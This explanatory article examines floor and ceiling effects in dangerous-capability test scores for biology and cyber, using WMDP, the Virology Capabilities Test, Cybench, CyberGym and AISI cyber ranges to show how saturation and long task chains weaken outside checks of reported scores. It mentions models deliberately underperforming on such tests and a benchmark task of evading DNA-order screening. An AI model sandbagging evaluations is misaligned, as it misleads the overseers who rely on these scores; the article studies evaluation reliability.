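# Floor and ceiling effects in predicting dangerous-capability test scores

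## What are floor and ceiling effects, and why do they matter for checking reported scores?

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that test-takers of different ability all score near its minimum. A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy that they all score near its maximum. For example, most adults would score near the maximum on a spelling test for seven-year-olds, so the test could not rank them by spelling ability. Both terms come from psychological and educational testing.

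Floor and ceiling effects cause particular trouble with dangerous-capability tests, which measure skills in AI models that could help someone cause severe harm. In such a test, a model might have to find the mistake in a virus-growing experiment or break into a simulated network. Developers run many of these tests on their own models and publish the scores. An outsider who cannot rerun a test can still check whether the published score is plausible for a model of that general ability. This check is only as reliable as the link between ability and score, which almost disappears near the floor and the ceiling.

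### Who runs the tests

Much of the testing happens inside the companies that build the most capable models. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes the usual routine. A developer decides in advance which capabilities it would find intolerable without safeguards, such as a real ability to help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, and tests each new model for them. The easiest method is to compare the new model with an older one that the developer judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer can often stop there. Otherwise it moves to more demanding studies, such as having novices work through a simulated attack with and without the model's help.

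Some outside bodies also test models, usually with the developer's cooperation. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave one unreleased model its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory virology, and the model scored 52.0%. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models' hacking skills before release.

In early 2025, Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that developers were implicitly relying on low scores on dangerous-capability tests to justify calling their models safe (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). The reasoning was that a model that fails a biology quiz could hardly help build a bioweapon, but this holds only if the low score is accurate.

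### Why outsiders want a check

It may not be right. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, collected cases in which scores depended heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance with suitable tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Meta ran some cyber tests on one of its models; when other researchers redid them with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill and later, counting several attempts instead of one, about 0.72. (Stein-Perlman adds that Meta's model did not in fact have dangerous cyber skills. Meta's tests just could not have shown that.)

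Choices of method can account for all of this without dishonesty. Still, a high score on a dangerous-capability test can require a developer to add safeguards, while a low score lets it proceed, so outsiders have reason to check low scores most carefully. A model can also score low because it refuses to answer or because it deliberately underperforms, which the Frontier Model Forum's report lists among the things testers should rule out.

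The obvious way to check a reported score is to run the test again, and *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* urges developers to publish enough detail for others to do so and compare results. But outsiders cannot rerun a private test. OpenAI, for example, has its own suite of 15 cyber ranges (simulated networks that the model must attack from end to end), which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) could include only by copying results from the company's reports. For tests like these, the public has little more than the reported score. Outsiders can still check that score against a prediction, which requires only the score itself and the scores of other models.

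### How the check works

The check starts with an estimate of the model's general ability, taken from its scores on many ordinary tests. The research institute Epoch AI publishes one such estimate, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150. The checker then works out how earlier models' scores on the dangerous-capability test rise with ability, and uses that relationship to predict the new model's score. The residual is the reported score minus this predicted score. If the residual is too large to be explained by noise, the checker raises an anomaly flag, meaning that the report deserves a closer look. The flag does not identify the cause, which could be weak elicitation or a model that is worse at biology than at everything else.

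Models' scores on different tests are closely related, which makes it possible to predict one score from others. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) condensed a dozen ordinary tests into one capability score per model and found that many supposed measures of safety rose and fell with it. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 tests. Two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation among models on the tests they had in common, and a method based on this finding recovered withheld scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points.

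No one appears to have published the whole check for dangerous-capability scores, though all of its parts are in print. The closest method is *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024), which looks for models whose scores on a public test exceed their real skill, typically because the questions leaked into the training data. It uses a set of trusted models to learn how scores on a second test of the same skill translate into scores on the suspect test. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the second test, which translates to an expected 37% on the suspect test, but it actually scores 72%. Resampling both the trusted models and the questions shows how rarely chance would produce a 35-point gap. The same method could check for scores that are too low by looking for gaps in the other direction. So far, the follow-up work has also looked for inflated scores, including *CleanScore*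 (2026), which reanalyses the answers released with ConStat.

For cyber tests, the nearest attempt at this check is Epoch AI's article on Anthropic's Mythos models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber tests into a cyber index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. This comparison shows whether a model is early for its date, but not whether its cyber scores fit its general ability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* comes closer to testing that. For example, a model with a maths index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general index of 160. A cyber index well below the general one would be the pattern to look for in this check, although Epoch AI does not use the numbers to audit anyone.

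### The curve that links ability to score

Epoch AI predicts a model's score on a test with a logistic curve, also called a sigmoid. It is S-shaped: flat near the bottom, steep in the middle, flat again near the top. The formula is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

The formula subtracts the test's difficulty from the model's ability, multiplies by the slope, and changes the sign of the result. It then raises *e* (about 2.718) to that power, adds one, and divides one by the total. The result is between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%.

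Difficulty is the ability level at which a model should score 50%. Slope is how quickly the expected score rises with ability near that point. Epoch AI explains that the slope depends on how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. If all the questions are about equally hard, the slope is steep, and models go from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them over a narrow range of ability. A mix of easy and hard questions gives a gentler slope and separates models over a wider range.

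Take an imaginary test with difficulty 145 and slope 0.2, and give models at three levels 5 more points of ability.

| Ability | Expected score | Expected score with 5 points more | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.42 |
| 145 | 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 175 | 99.75% | 99.91% | 0.16 |

The first row shows a floor effect and the last a ceiling effect. The same 5-point ECI gain raises the score about 55 times as much in the middle as at the bottom, and nearly 150 times as much as at the top. According to Epoch AI, when the ECI was launched, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that METR measures. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half the time. So a model at 175 could double its time horizon and gain less than a fifth of a percentage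 point on this test.

The log-odds of a score is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 50% has log-odds of 0 and 73.1% has log-odds of 1. In the three rows of the table, the log-odds go from −6 to −5, from 0 to 1 and from 6 to 7. They rise by exactly 1 each time, which is the slope times the 5 added points. On this scale the S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, which is easier to fit, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that their best predictor worked on it. But converting scores to log-odds cannot restore detail that the test never recorded. On a test of 322 questions, one question is worth 0.31 percentage points, about twice the gain in the last row.

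### What the flat ends do to a residual

Solving the formula for ability converts a reported score into an implied ability, equal to difficulty plus the score's log-odds divided by slope. The shortfall is how far this implied ability falls below the predicted ability. Unlike a residual, which is in percentage points of score, a shortfall is in points of ability.

Suppose a model has a general ability of 150, so that its expected score on the imaginary test is 73.1%, and its developer reports 50%. The residual is −23.1 points, and the reported score implies an ability of 145, a shortfall of 5. A model of ability 180 with the same shortfall would have an expected score of 99.91% and a reported score of 99.75%, so its residual would be only −0.16 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the ordinary variation between runs with identical prompts at 1 to 3 points, and at more than 5 when the testing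 software differs. The same shortfall in ability is therefore easy to detect in the first model but impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation in the second.

A large shortfall is easier to detect near the ceiling than near the floor, however. If the model of ability 180 performed like one of ability 145, its reported score would drop to 50%. A model of ability 115 has an expected score of only 0.25%, so its residual could not go below −0.25 points even if its developer had elicited nothing from it. How large a shortfall must be to stand out from the noise depends on the test as well as on the model's place on the curve.

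Real scores behave in much the same way, though less neatly. In Epoch AI's data, Gemma 2 9B and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 are more than six points apart on the ECI, yet both scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems. Higher up the scale, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini at its medium setting are slightly less than six points apart, and they scored 38% and 78% on the same problems. GSM8K, a much easier set of school maths questions, shows a ceiling. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored 89% on it and the March 2023 GPT-4 scored 92%, though they are nearly nine ECI points apart. Individual models stray from the curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 at its default setting ranks a little above GPT-4.1 on the ECI but scored slightly lower on the competition problems, at 36%.

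A test is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling can be below 100%, because faulty questions may make a perfect score impossible. The floor can be above zero, because guessing on four-option questions earns about 25%, and such scores need rescaling before the formula applies. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), warned that models saturate some tests within months, though those tests were meant to stay hard for years.

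Ceiling effects can hide a difference between two models. Some observers thought Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that this was partly because people were comparing an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. But many of the tests first used for the comparison were also close to saturated, so the stronger released version had little room to score higher. Harder tests that came out later showed a large gap.

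Saturation also makes predictions look more accurate. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested what makes a score easy to predict and found smaller errors on tests where the models' scores were close together. If every strong model gets 97%, then 97% is a safe guess for the next one, and the residual will be small whether the developer tested the model carefully or missed much of its ability.

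## Which biology and cyber tests have reached their ceilings, and how fast?

Four public tests, two in biology and two in cybersecurity, no longer distinguish between the strongest models. All four reached that point within twenty months of publication.

| Test | Field | Published | Called saturated | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Biology, chemistry | March 2024 | June 2025 | 15 |
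| LAB-Bench | Biology | July 2024 | June 2025 | 11 |
| Cybench | Hacking | August 2024 | April 2026 | 20 |
| CyberGym | Hacking | June 2025 | September 2026 | 15 |

The fourth column gives the date of a published statement by a developer or reviewer, so the scores may have flattened earlier. It is harder to tell whether the Virology Capabilities Test has reached its ceiling, because the best models still miss about four in ten of its questions, but their scores have hardly moved since April 2026.

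### WMDP and LAB-Bench

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) reviewed how eight developers tested their models for biological risk. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had released nothing to show whether they ran such tests. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The public sets that came up most often were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test.

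The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about potentially hazardous knowledge in biology and 408 in chemistry. Ho and Berg think many of the questions read like a science quiz. They suspect this is because the test was designed to help researchers develop "unlearning", the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, rather than to measure laboratory skill.

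LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is also multiple-choice but closer to daily research work. Its questions cover reading figures, manipulating DNA sequences, planning cloning experiments and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. FutureHouse wrote the protocol questions by inserting errors into published protocols. OpenAI uses its own open-ended version of the protocol questions.

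In early 2023, models mostly scored below human experts on public biology tests of this kind. By June 2025 the best models had clearly passed the experts and were close to full marks on most of the tests, and Ho and Berg judged both WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated. Developers then began to drop such tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the document published in April that describes the model and its test results, leaves out every chemical and biological test that the older Claude Opus 4.5 had saturated. It still includes LAB-Bench's figure questions, but among the ordinary tests of image understanding.

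Losing these tests makes it harder for outsiders to check reported scores. Ho and Berg observed that, apart from the saturated public tests, outsiders rarely knew how one developer's model performed on another developer's test. For instance, they could not say how OpenAI's o4-mini would do on Anthropic's private trial of bioweapons acquisition, though o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. A prediction would rely on the tests with scores from the most models, and those were the tests that had reached their ceilings.

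### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's 322 questions are about solving problems in complex virology experiments, and often include an image to interpret. SecureBio wrote them so that a web search would not turn up the answers, and many depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. In the recommended format, each question comes with a list of statements, and a model scores only if it selects every correct one and no incorrect one. A list of five statements allows 32 selections, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

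Ho and Berg considered this test much more informative about real biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. It targets practical knowledge relevant to making animal pathogens, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general and WMDP mostly covers textbook knowledge. They also doubted that the errors inserted into LAB-Bench's protocols resemble the mistakes people make in the lab, and added that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

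In June 2025 the highest score on the virology test was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3. A month earlier, in the system card for Claude 4, Anthropic had called the test saturated because its model had beaten the expert average. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because a ceiling of about 44% would mean that more than half of the questions were faulty or unanswerable. They found that implausible given how carefully SecureBio had reviewed the questions.

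Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reaching the ceiling. Anthropic treats any score at or above the experts' 22.1% as a sign of notable capability, so once a model has passed that line, a higher score changes little in Anthropic's decision. An outside check depends on whether scores still rise with ability, and they did.

| Test-taker | Reported | Original version | Updated version |
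|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 2025 | 22.1% | – |
| OpenAI o3 | June 2025 | 43.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 48.3% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | June 2026 | 50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 47% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | – | 58% |

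The June figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, and the last two rows and the updated scores come from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Between the two cards, Anthropic changed its version of the test to work with newer models' reasoning settings. The change lowered Opus 5's score by four points and raised Mythos 5's by three, which reversed their order. Anthropic reasonably did not consider the differences meaningful, so a gap of three or four points between two models near the top of this table is very weak evidence that one is more capable.

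No Claude model in the table has scored above 59%, and Mythos 5.1 did no better than Mythos Preview five months earlier. This could be a ceiling well short of 100%. Ho and Berg mentioned that the questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert agreement, and a model cannot reliably earn points where the answer key is debatable. But flat scores do not prove a ceiling, since Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scored 48%, 50% and 47% before Opus 5 reached 55% or 59%, depending on the version.

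The other explanation is that the latest models are no better at this kind of biology, in which case the flat scores are accurate. Some evidence supports this. The biology experts who tried to get dangerous help from both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model equal or worse. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. Ho and Berg noted that models do better when the same questions come in simple multiple-choice or open-ended form, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the format. The choice of run matters too. For its April biology results, Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model, including one without safety training, and published the highest score on each test. A developer that reported one run of its finished model would tend to publish a lower score for the same ability.

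Anthropic's private biology tests have similar problems near their ceilings. Anthropic grades two long virology tasks against a rubric and considers scores above 0.80 notable. On the second task, Opus 4.6 scored 0.91, Mythos Preview 0.94, Mythos 5 0.91 and Mythos 5.1 0.87. On the first, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below Mythos Preview's 0.81. Anthropic did not believe that the model had lost any relevant ability. It traced the drop to shorter answers that skipped small steps for which the rubric gives credit, so the change in writing style affected the score more than the new generation of models did.

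Sometimes a developer can raise the ceiling of a test by scoring it more strictly. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model receives measurements for some RNA sequences, predicts how well others will perform and designs better ones. Anthropic originally scored the accuracy of the predictions over all sequences and the quality of the single best design. It added accuracy on the top 5% of sequences and the median quality of all designs after finding that these separated its recent models better. It still uses the old measures to compare models with the 57 people who took the test.

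### ABC-Bench, a test of doing instead of answering

Question sets do not show whether a model can carry out work with software tools. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three tasks. In Fragment Design, a model designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In Screening Evasion, it tries to disguise such pieces from the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code for a laboratory robot to assemble DNA. A program grades each result against fixed criteria and gives partial credit, and every model attempted each task ten times.

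For comparison, the researchers recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming, and gave them up to five hours per task. The next table shows their average score alongside those of two models that rarely or never refused the tasks: Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

| Task | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
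|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 33% | 96% | 94% |
| Screening Evasion | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 20% | 51% | 100% |

The 2025 model had already reached the ceiling on Fragment Design, and the newer model reached it on the robot task. Screening Evasion still separated the two models by 39 points. An average over all three tasks would have hidden these differences. Liu and colleagues attribute them to the saturated tasks resting on well-documented methods, while Screening Evasion has no published protocol and requires a model to combine known principles in a new way.

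Refusals make other models' scores harder to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every Screening Evasion attempt, so they have no score on the one task where scores had not reached the ceiling. Opus 4.6 scored 100% on Fragment Design, but that counts only the attempts it did not refuse, which were fewer than half. Developers can avoid most of this by testing a version without safety training, which outsiders usually cannot do.

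The human scores may be too low as well. Liu and colleagues conceded that a biologist would normally do Fragment Design with a dedicated design tool rather than by writing a program, and some of the experts' errors were coding errors. The gap between models and experts on these tasks is therefore partly due to programming skill.

Anthropic also runs SecureBio's screening task, with ten target pathogens and five grading criteria. All the models Anthropic compared in September 2026 scored the maximum on two criteria and differed on the other three. Mythos 5.1 met all five criteria for one of the ten pathogens, and Mythos 5 had done so for two. The test therefore had a ceiling on two criteria and came close to a floor on the combined result. Anthropic plans to drop it for a different reason: the automatic grader can pass designs that would not work biologically and reject some that might.

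### Cybench

Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks from four hacking competitions. In each task, the model has to break into or decipher something to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which makes grading simple. Anthropic compares models' Cybench scores only with one another, not with a human score.

Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran in April 2026. This score, which Anthropic labels "pass@1", is the success rate of a single attempt. To measure it more precisely, Anthropic had the model try each task ten times, and all 350 attempts succeeded.

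A multi-attempt score counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, so it can be much higher than a single-attempt score. Suppose a model's single-attempt score is 17%. If it always solves only the same 17% of tasks, ten attempts leave its score at 17%. If it has a 17% chance on every task, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%, and with thirty attempts it exceeds 99%. A real model falls somewhere in between, so converting one kind of score into the other requires the results for each task. A history of Cybench scores that mixes the two kinds will contain jumps that come from the scoring method rather than from changes in the models.

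Mythos Preview's 100% covers only 35 of the test's 40 tasks, because infrastructure constraints kept Anthropic from running the rest. If the model had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5%. Anthropic also found that its grader had marked some correct answers as wrong, and warned that its new scores might not match those it had published before. Some of the older scores were therefore too low, and in a curve fitted to the published scores, a corrected score can look like a sudden gain.

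Anthropic concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the most capable models. Mythos Preview had also saturated nearly all of Anthropic's other CTF-style tests, and the company was considering whether to keep reporting such results. By June it had stopped running Cybench, explaining in the card for Mythos 5 that the test "no longer captures changes in model capabilities".

### CyberGym

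CyberGym is larger and closer to real security work. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model receives a general description of a known flaw in real open-source software and has to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic's scores are based on only one attempt at each task.

In the April 2026 card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65% on CyberGym, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67%, and Mythos Preview scored 83%. Two months later, Opus 4.8 scored 78.1% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. The two Mythos models differed by about ten of the 1,507 tasks. With one attempt at each task, chance alone moves a score at this level by about one percentage point either way, so the gap is too small to show which model is better. In the September card, Anthropic said it had retired CyberGym "due to saturation".

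CyberGym was retired with about 16% of its tasks unsolved, while Cybench stayed in use until the score was perfect. CyberGym's limit may have lain partly in the test itself, because a harder exercise separated three models that it had scored within six points of one another. When the models had to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Anthropic reported 8.8% for Opus 4.8, 70.8% for Mythos Preview and 88.4% for Mythos 5. The comparison is only suggestive, since writing an attack is a different skill from reproducing a flaw, as CyberGym requires. Britain's AI Security Institute found the two Mythos models about equal on its own cyber tests.

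A second CyberGym measure reached its ceiling even sooner. Anthropic also counted how often a model crashed the target software, whether or not it triggered the described flaw. Opus 4.8 caused a crash on 95.7% of tasks, Mythos Preview on 97.1% and Mythos 5 on 99.4%.

David Slater, co-founder of the AI security company Armadin, told Axios that by the last quarter of 2025 his firm already considered public cyber benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Its agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks. However, Armadin had given those agents additional training and human expertise, and it sells a more realistic kind of testing. The scores of general-purpose models levelled off later. In the April 2026 comparison, Opus 4.6 still failed a third of CyberGym's tasks, and Mythos Preview scored clearly higher.

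### What a full score establishes

A saturated test can still be useful. If its questions measure a skill, a score near the maximum shows that models have that skill. Cybench no longer ranks the leading models, but Mythos Preview's 350 successes in 350 attempts leave little doubt that it can solve staged hacking puzzles of that kind. A developer deciding whether a model needs safeguards may not need the test to show more than that.

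ABC-Bench offers the best support for this reply, because Liu and colleagues checked one of its tasks in a laboratory. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write code for a real robot to assemble DNA. A human assistant photographed the equipment for the model, ran its code and passed back any error messages until the code ran. All three experiments produced DNA with the expected sequence. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, probably because it did not always check its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it was always told about errors. A high score on the robot task therefore does correspond to real laboratory results.

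The strength of the reply depends on whether the questions are valid, and there is less reason to think so for WMDP and LAB-Bench. Full marks on WMDP show that a model knows what is in the textbooks. Ho and Berg gave more weight to the virology test, where models had outscored experts on practical questions. They thought this made it somewhat more credible that models could help amateur bioterrorists, though they remained sceptical of inferring real help from any question set.

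### Why saturation says little about biological risk

Ho and Berg write that a low score on these tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is highly ambiguous. So once models reach a biology test's ceiling, developers lose a source of reassurance without gaining clear evidence of danger.

Making a biological weapon involves physical work. Some sceptics stress that it takes tacit knowledge that people acquire only with their hands, which no written test measures. Others point out that a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg found both objections reasonable but not decisive. Expert virologists do not seem to rank hands-on skill far above the other obstacles, and quite a lot of people already have access to suitable laboratories. Some tacit knowledge is not physical, so Ho and Berg thought that even people who see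 tacit knowledge as the main obstacle should take some notice when models do well on the virology test.

An Anthropic experiment with Mythos Preview shows how wide the gap can be even before anyone enters a laboratory. PhD-level biologists with no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures for the twelve participants who used Mythos Preview, 6.6 for those who used Opus 4.6, and 5.6 for those who used Opus 4.5. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. No participant produced a complete protocol.

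The same model scored 57.4% on the virology test, more than two and a half times the experts' average. Its users wrote better protocols than people who had only the internet. But a model that beats experts on individual questions can still leave several fatal mistakes in a long procedure. The groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to finish while the others had three, so the ranking of the older models means little.

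Developers have to act before such doubts are settled. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but it could no longer clearly rule this out. Ho and Berg considered the decision largely justified. They expected that harder tests and physical laboratory trials would be needed to narrow the uncertainty, though even the trials could mislead. A trial might overstate a model's help if its task were too simple or if the organisers supplied a laboratory that an attacker would have to build, and understate it if the trial were shorter than a determined attacker's effort.

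## Why do some tests stay near zero and then jump?

On some dangerous-capability tests, every model scores at or near zero for a long time, and then the best models begin to pass within a generation or two. Most of these tests consist of long tasks, and a model earns credit only by completing a whole task, so steady improvement at the individual steps can produce a sudden rise in the score.

Tests that stay near zero and then jump make it harder to check reported scores against predictions. Before the jump, models score near zero whether or not they are elicited well, so the check can't detect weak elicitation. When scores start to rise, predictions based on older models will still be close to 0%, so the check would flag an honest report of 30% as an anomaly.

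### How a chain of steps produces a jump

Suppose a task has 20 steps, a model has the same chance of success at each one, and a single failure ruins the attempt. The model's chance of completing the task is then its chance per step raised to the 20th power.

| Success per step | Log-odds per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.2% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 12.2% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 35.8% |
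| 98% | 3.89 | 66.8% |

From each row to the next, the model's log-odds of succeeding at each step rise by roughly even amounts (0.81, 0.75 and 0.95), but its chance of completing the task rises by 11, 24 and 31 percentage points.

The floor extends well below the table's first row. When a model's success rate per step rises from 50% to 80%, its log-odds increase by 1.39, more than any gain in the table, but its chance of finishing rises only from about one in a million to about one in 87. A tester who made ten attempts with the 80% model would see no successes 89% of the time. Even with the 90% model, all ten attempts would fail 27% of the time.

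Scores on shorter tasks rise from near zero sooner as models improve. If a task had 5 steps instead of 20, a model that completes each step 80% of the time would finish about a third of its attempts.

Biology has chains of this kind too. In Anthropic's virology trial, people using Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of 18 possible critical failures. If every failure were equally likely and independent, the chance of a flawless protocol would be 0.7%. At an average of 1.8 failures, which is Anthropic's threshold, it would be 15%. A score that counted only flawless protocols would therefore stay near zero even as the protocols improved a great deal.

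The formula simplifies real tasks, in which steps differ in difficulty and a model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it. Joining the steps together is also a separate skill. *CyScenarioBench*, a set of simulated attacks from the security company Irregular, is based on the observation that models often do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. Its score is the share of runs that a model completes from end to end. In Epoch AI's compilation, Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored 0%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16.6%, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Mythos 5 36.7%.

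### AISI's hacking tests

Scores on several of the tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have risen from near zero. AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels by how much experience a human would need. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, which call for less than a year's experience. By late 2025 the best models completed about half.

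Expert-level tasks typically require more than ten years' experience, and no model completed one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports. AISI averaged five runs, with up to 50 million tokens each. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and testers use them to measure how much work they allow it.)

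AISI also builds cyber ranges (simulated networks for AI models to attack). "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. "Zero Energy", the newest and hardest, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

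| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
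| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the results for the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, which was 2 successes in 10 runs. With ten runs, a difference of one success means very little.

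The number of steps in a range is a poor guide to its difficulty. The newer Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, twice as often as Cooling Tower, which has 7. If all the steps within a range were equally hard, its success rate per step would have been about 98% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower.

A score of zero doesn't show which step stopped the model. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

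Scores on Zero Energy went from the floor to the ceiling with none in between. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. AISI had spent five months building it and expected it to last much longer. These results would be almost useless for fitting a curve, because they show only that the difficulty lies somewhere between Sol's ability and Astra's, and any steep enough slope would fit.

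The size of this jump may partly reflect how AISI ran the test and which models it compared. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several of AISI's caveats, including that a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended, and that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Thesis9 also describes Sol as OpenAI's cheaper line, so some of the gap may reflect a difference in model tier rather than generation. Refusals are a less likely explanation, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

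Time and cost can still distinguish two models that both score 100%. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

### Tests of exploit development

Exploit development means turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Two tests of this skill show why some scores jump while others rise gradually.

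*ExploitGym* (2026) contains 898 flaws and gives a model a point only if it uses the given flaw to gain full control. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Mythos Preview on 157. Mythos Preview's score is 17% of the total, or about 27% of the flaws usable for a full attack, which Epoch AI puts at about 65% of the total. These models scored above zero despite all-or-nothing scoring because the flaws vary in difficulty and a weaker model can still exploit the easier ones.

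Scores jumped on one part of ExploitGym, the flaws in the kernel, which is the core of an operating system. GPT-5.4 succeeded on one of these flaws and GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22. On the other two parts, successes less than doubled between the two models, from 38 to 71 and from 15 to 27. Mythos Preview had the highest total but succeeded on only 12 of the kernel flaws, so the total shows neither the jump nor the different ranking of the models on that part.

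Anthropic's Firefox test, on which Mythos Preview scored far above Opus 4.8, gives a model five attempts at each of 50 starting points and grades each attempt 0, 0.5 or 1. Although the test looks similar to ExploitGym, its starting points were not 50 tasks of different difficulty, because almost every successful Mythos Preview run ended up using the same two flaws, whatever its starting point. Once a model could reliably exploit those two flaws, it could succeed almost anywhere in the test.

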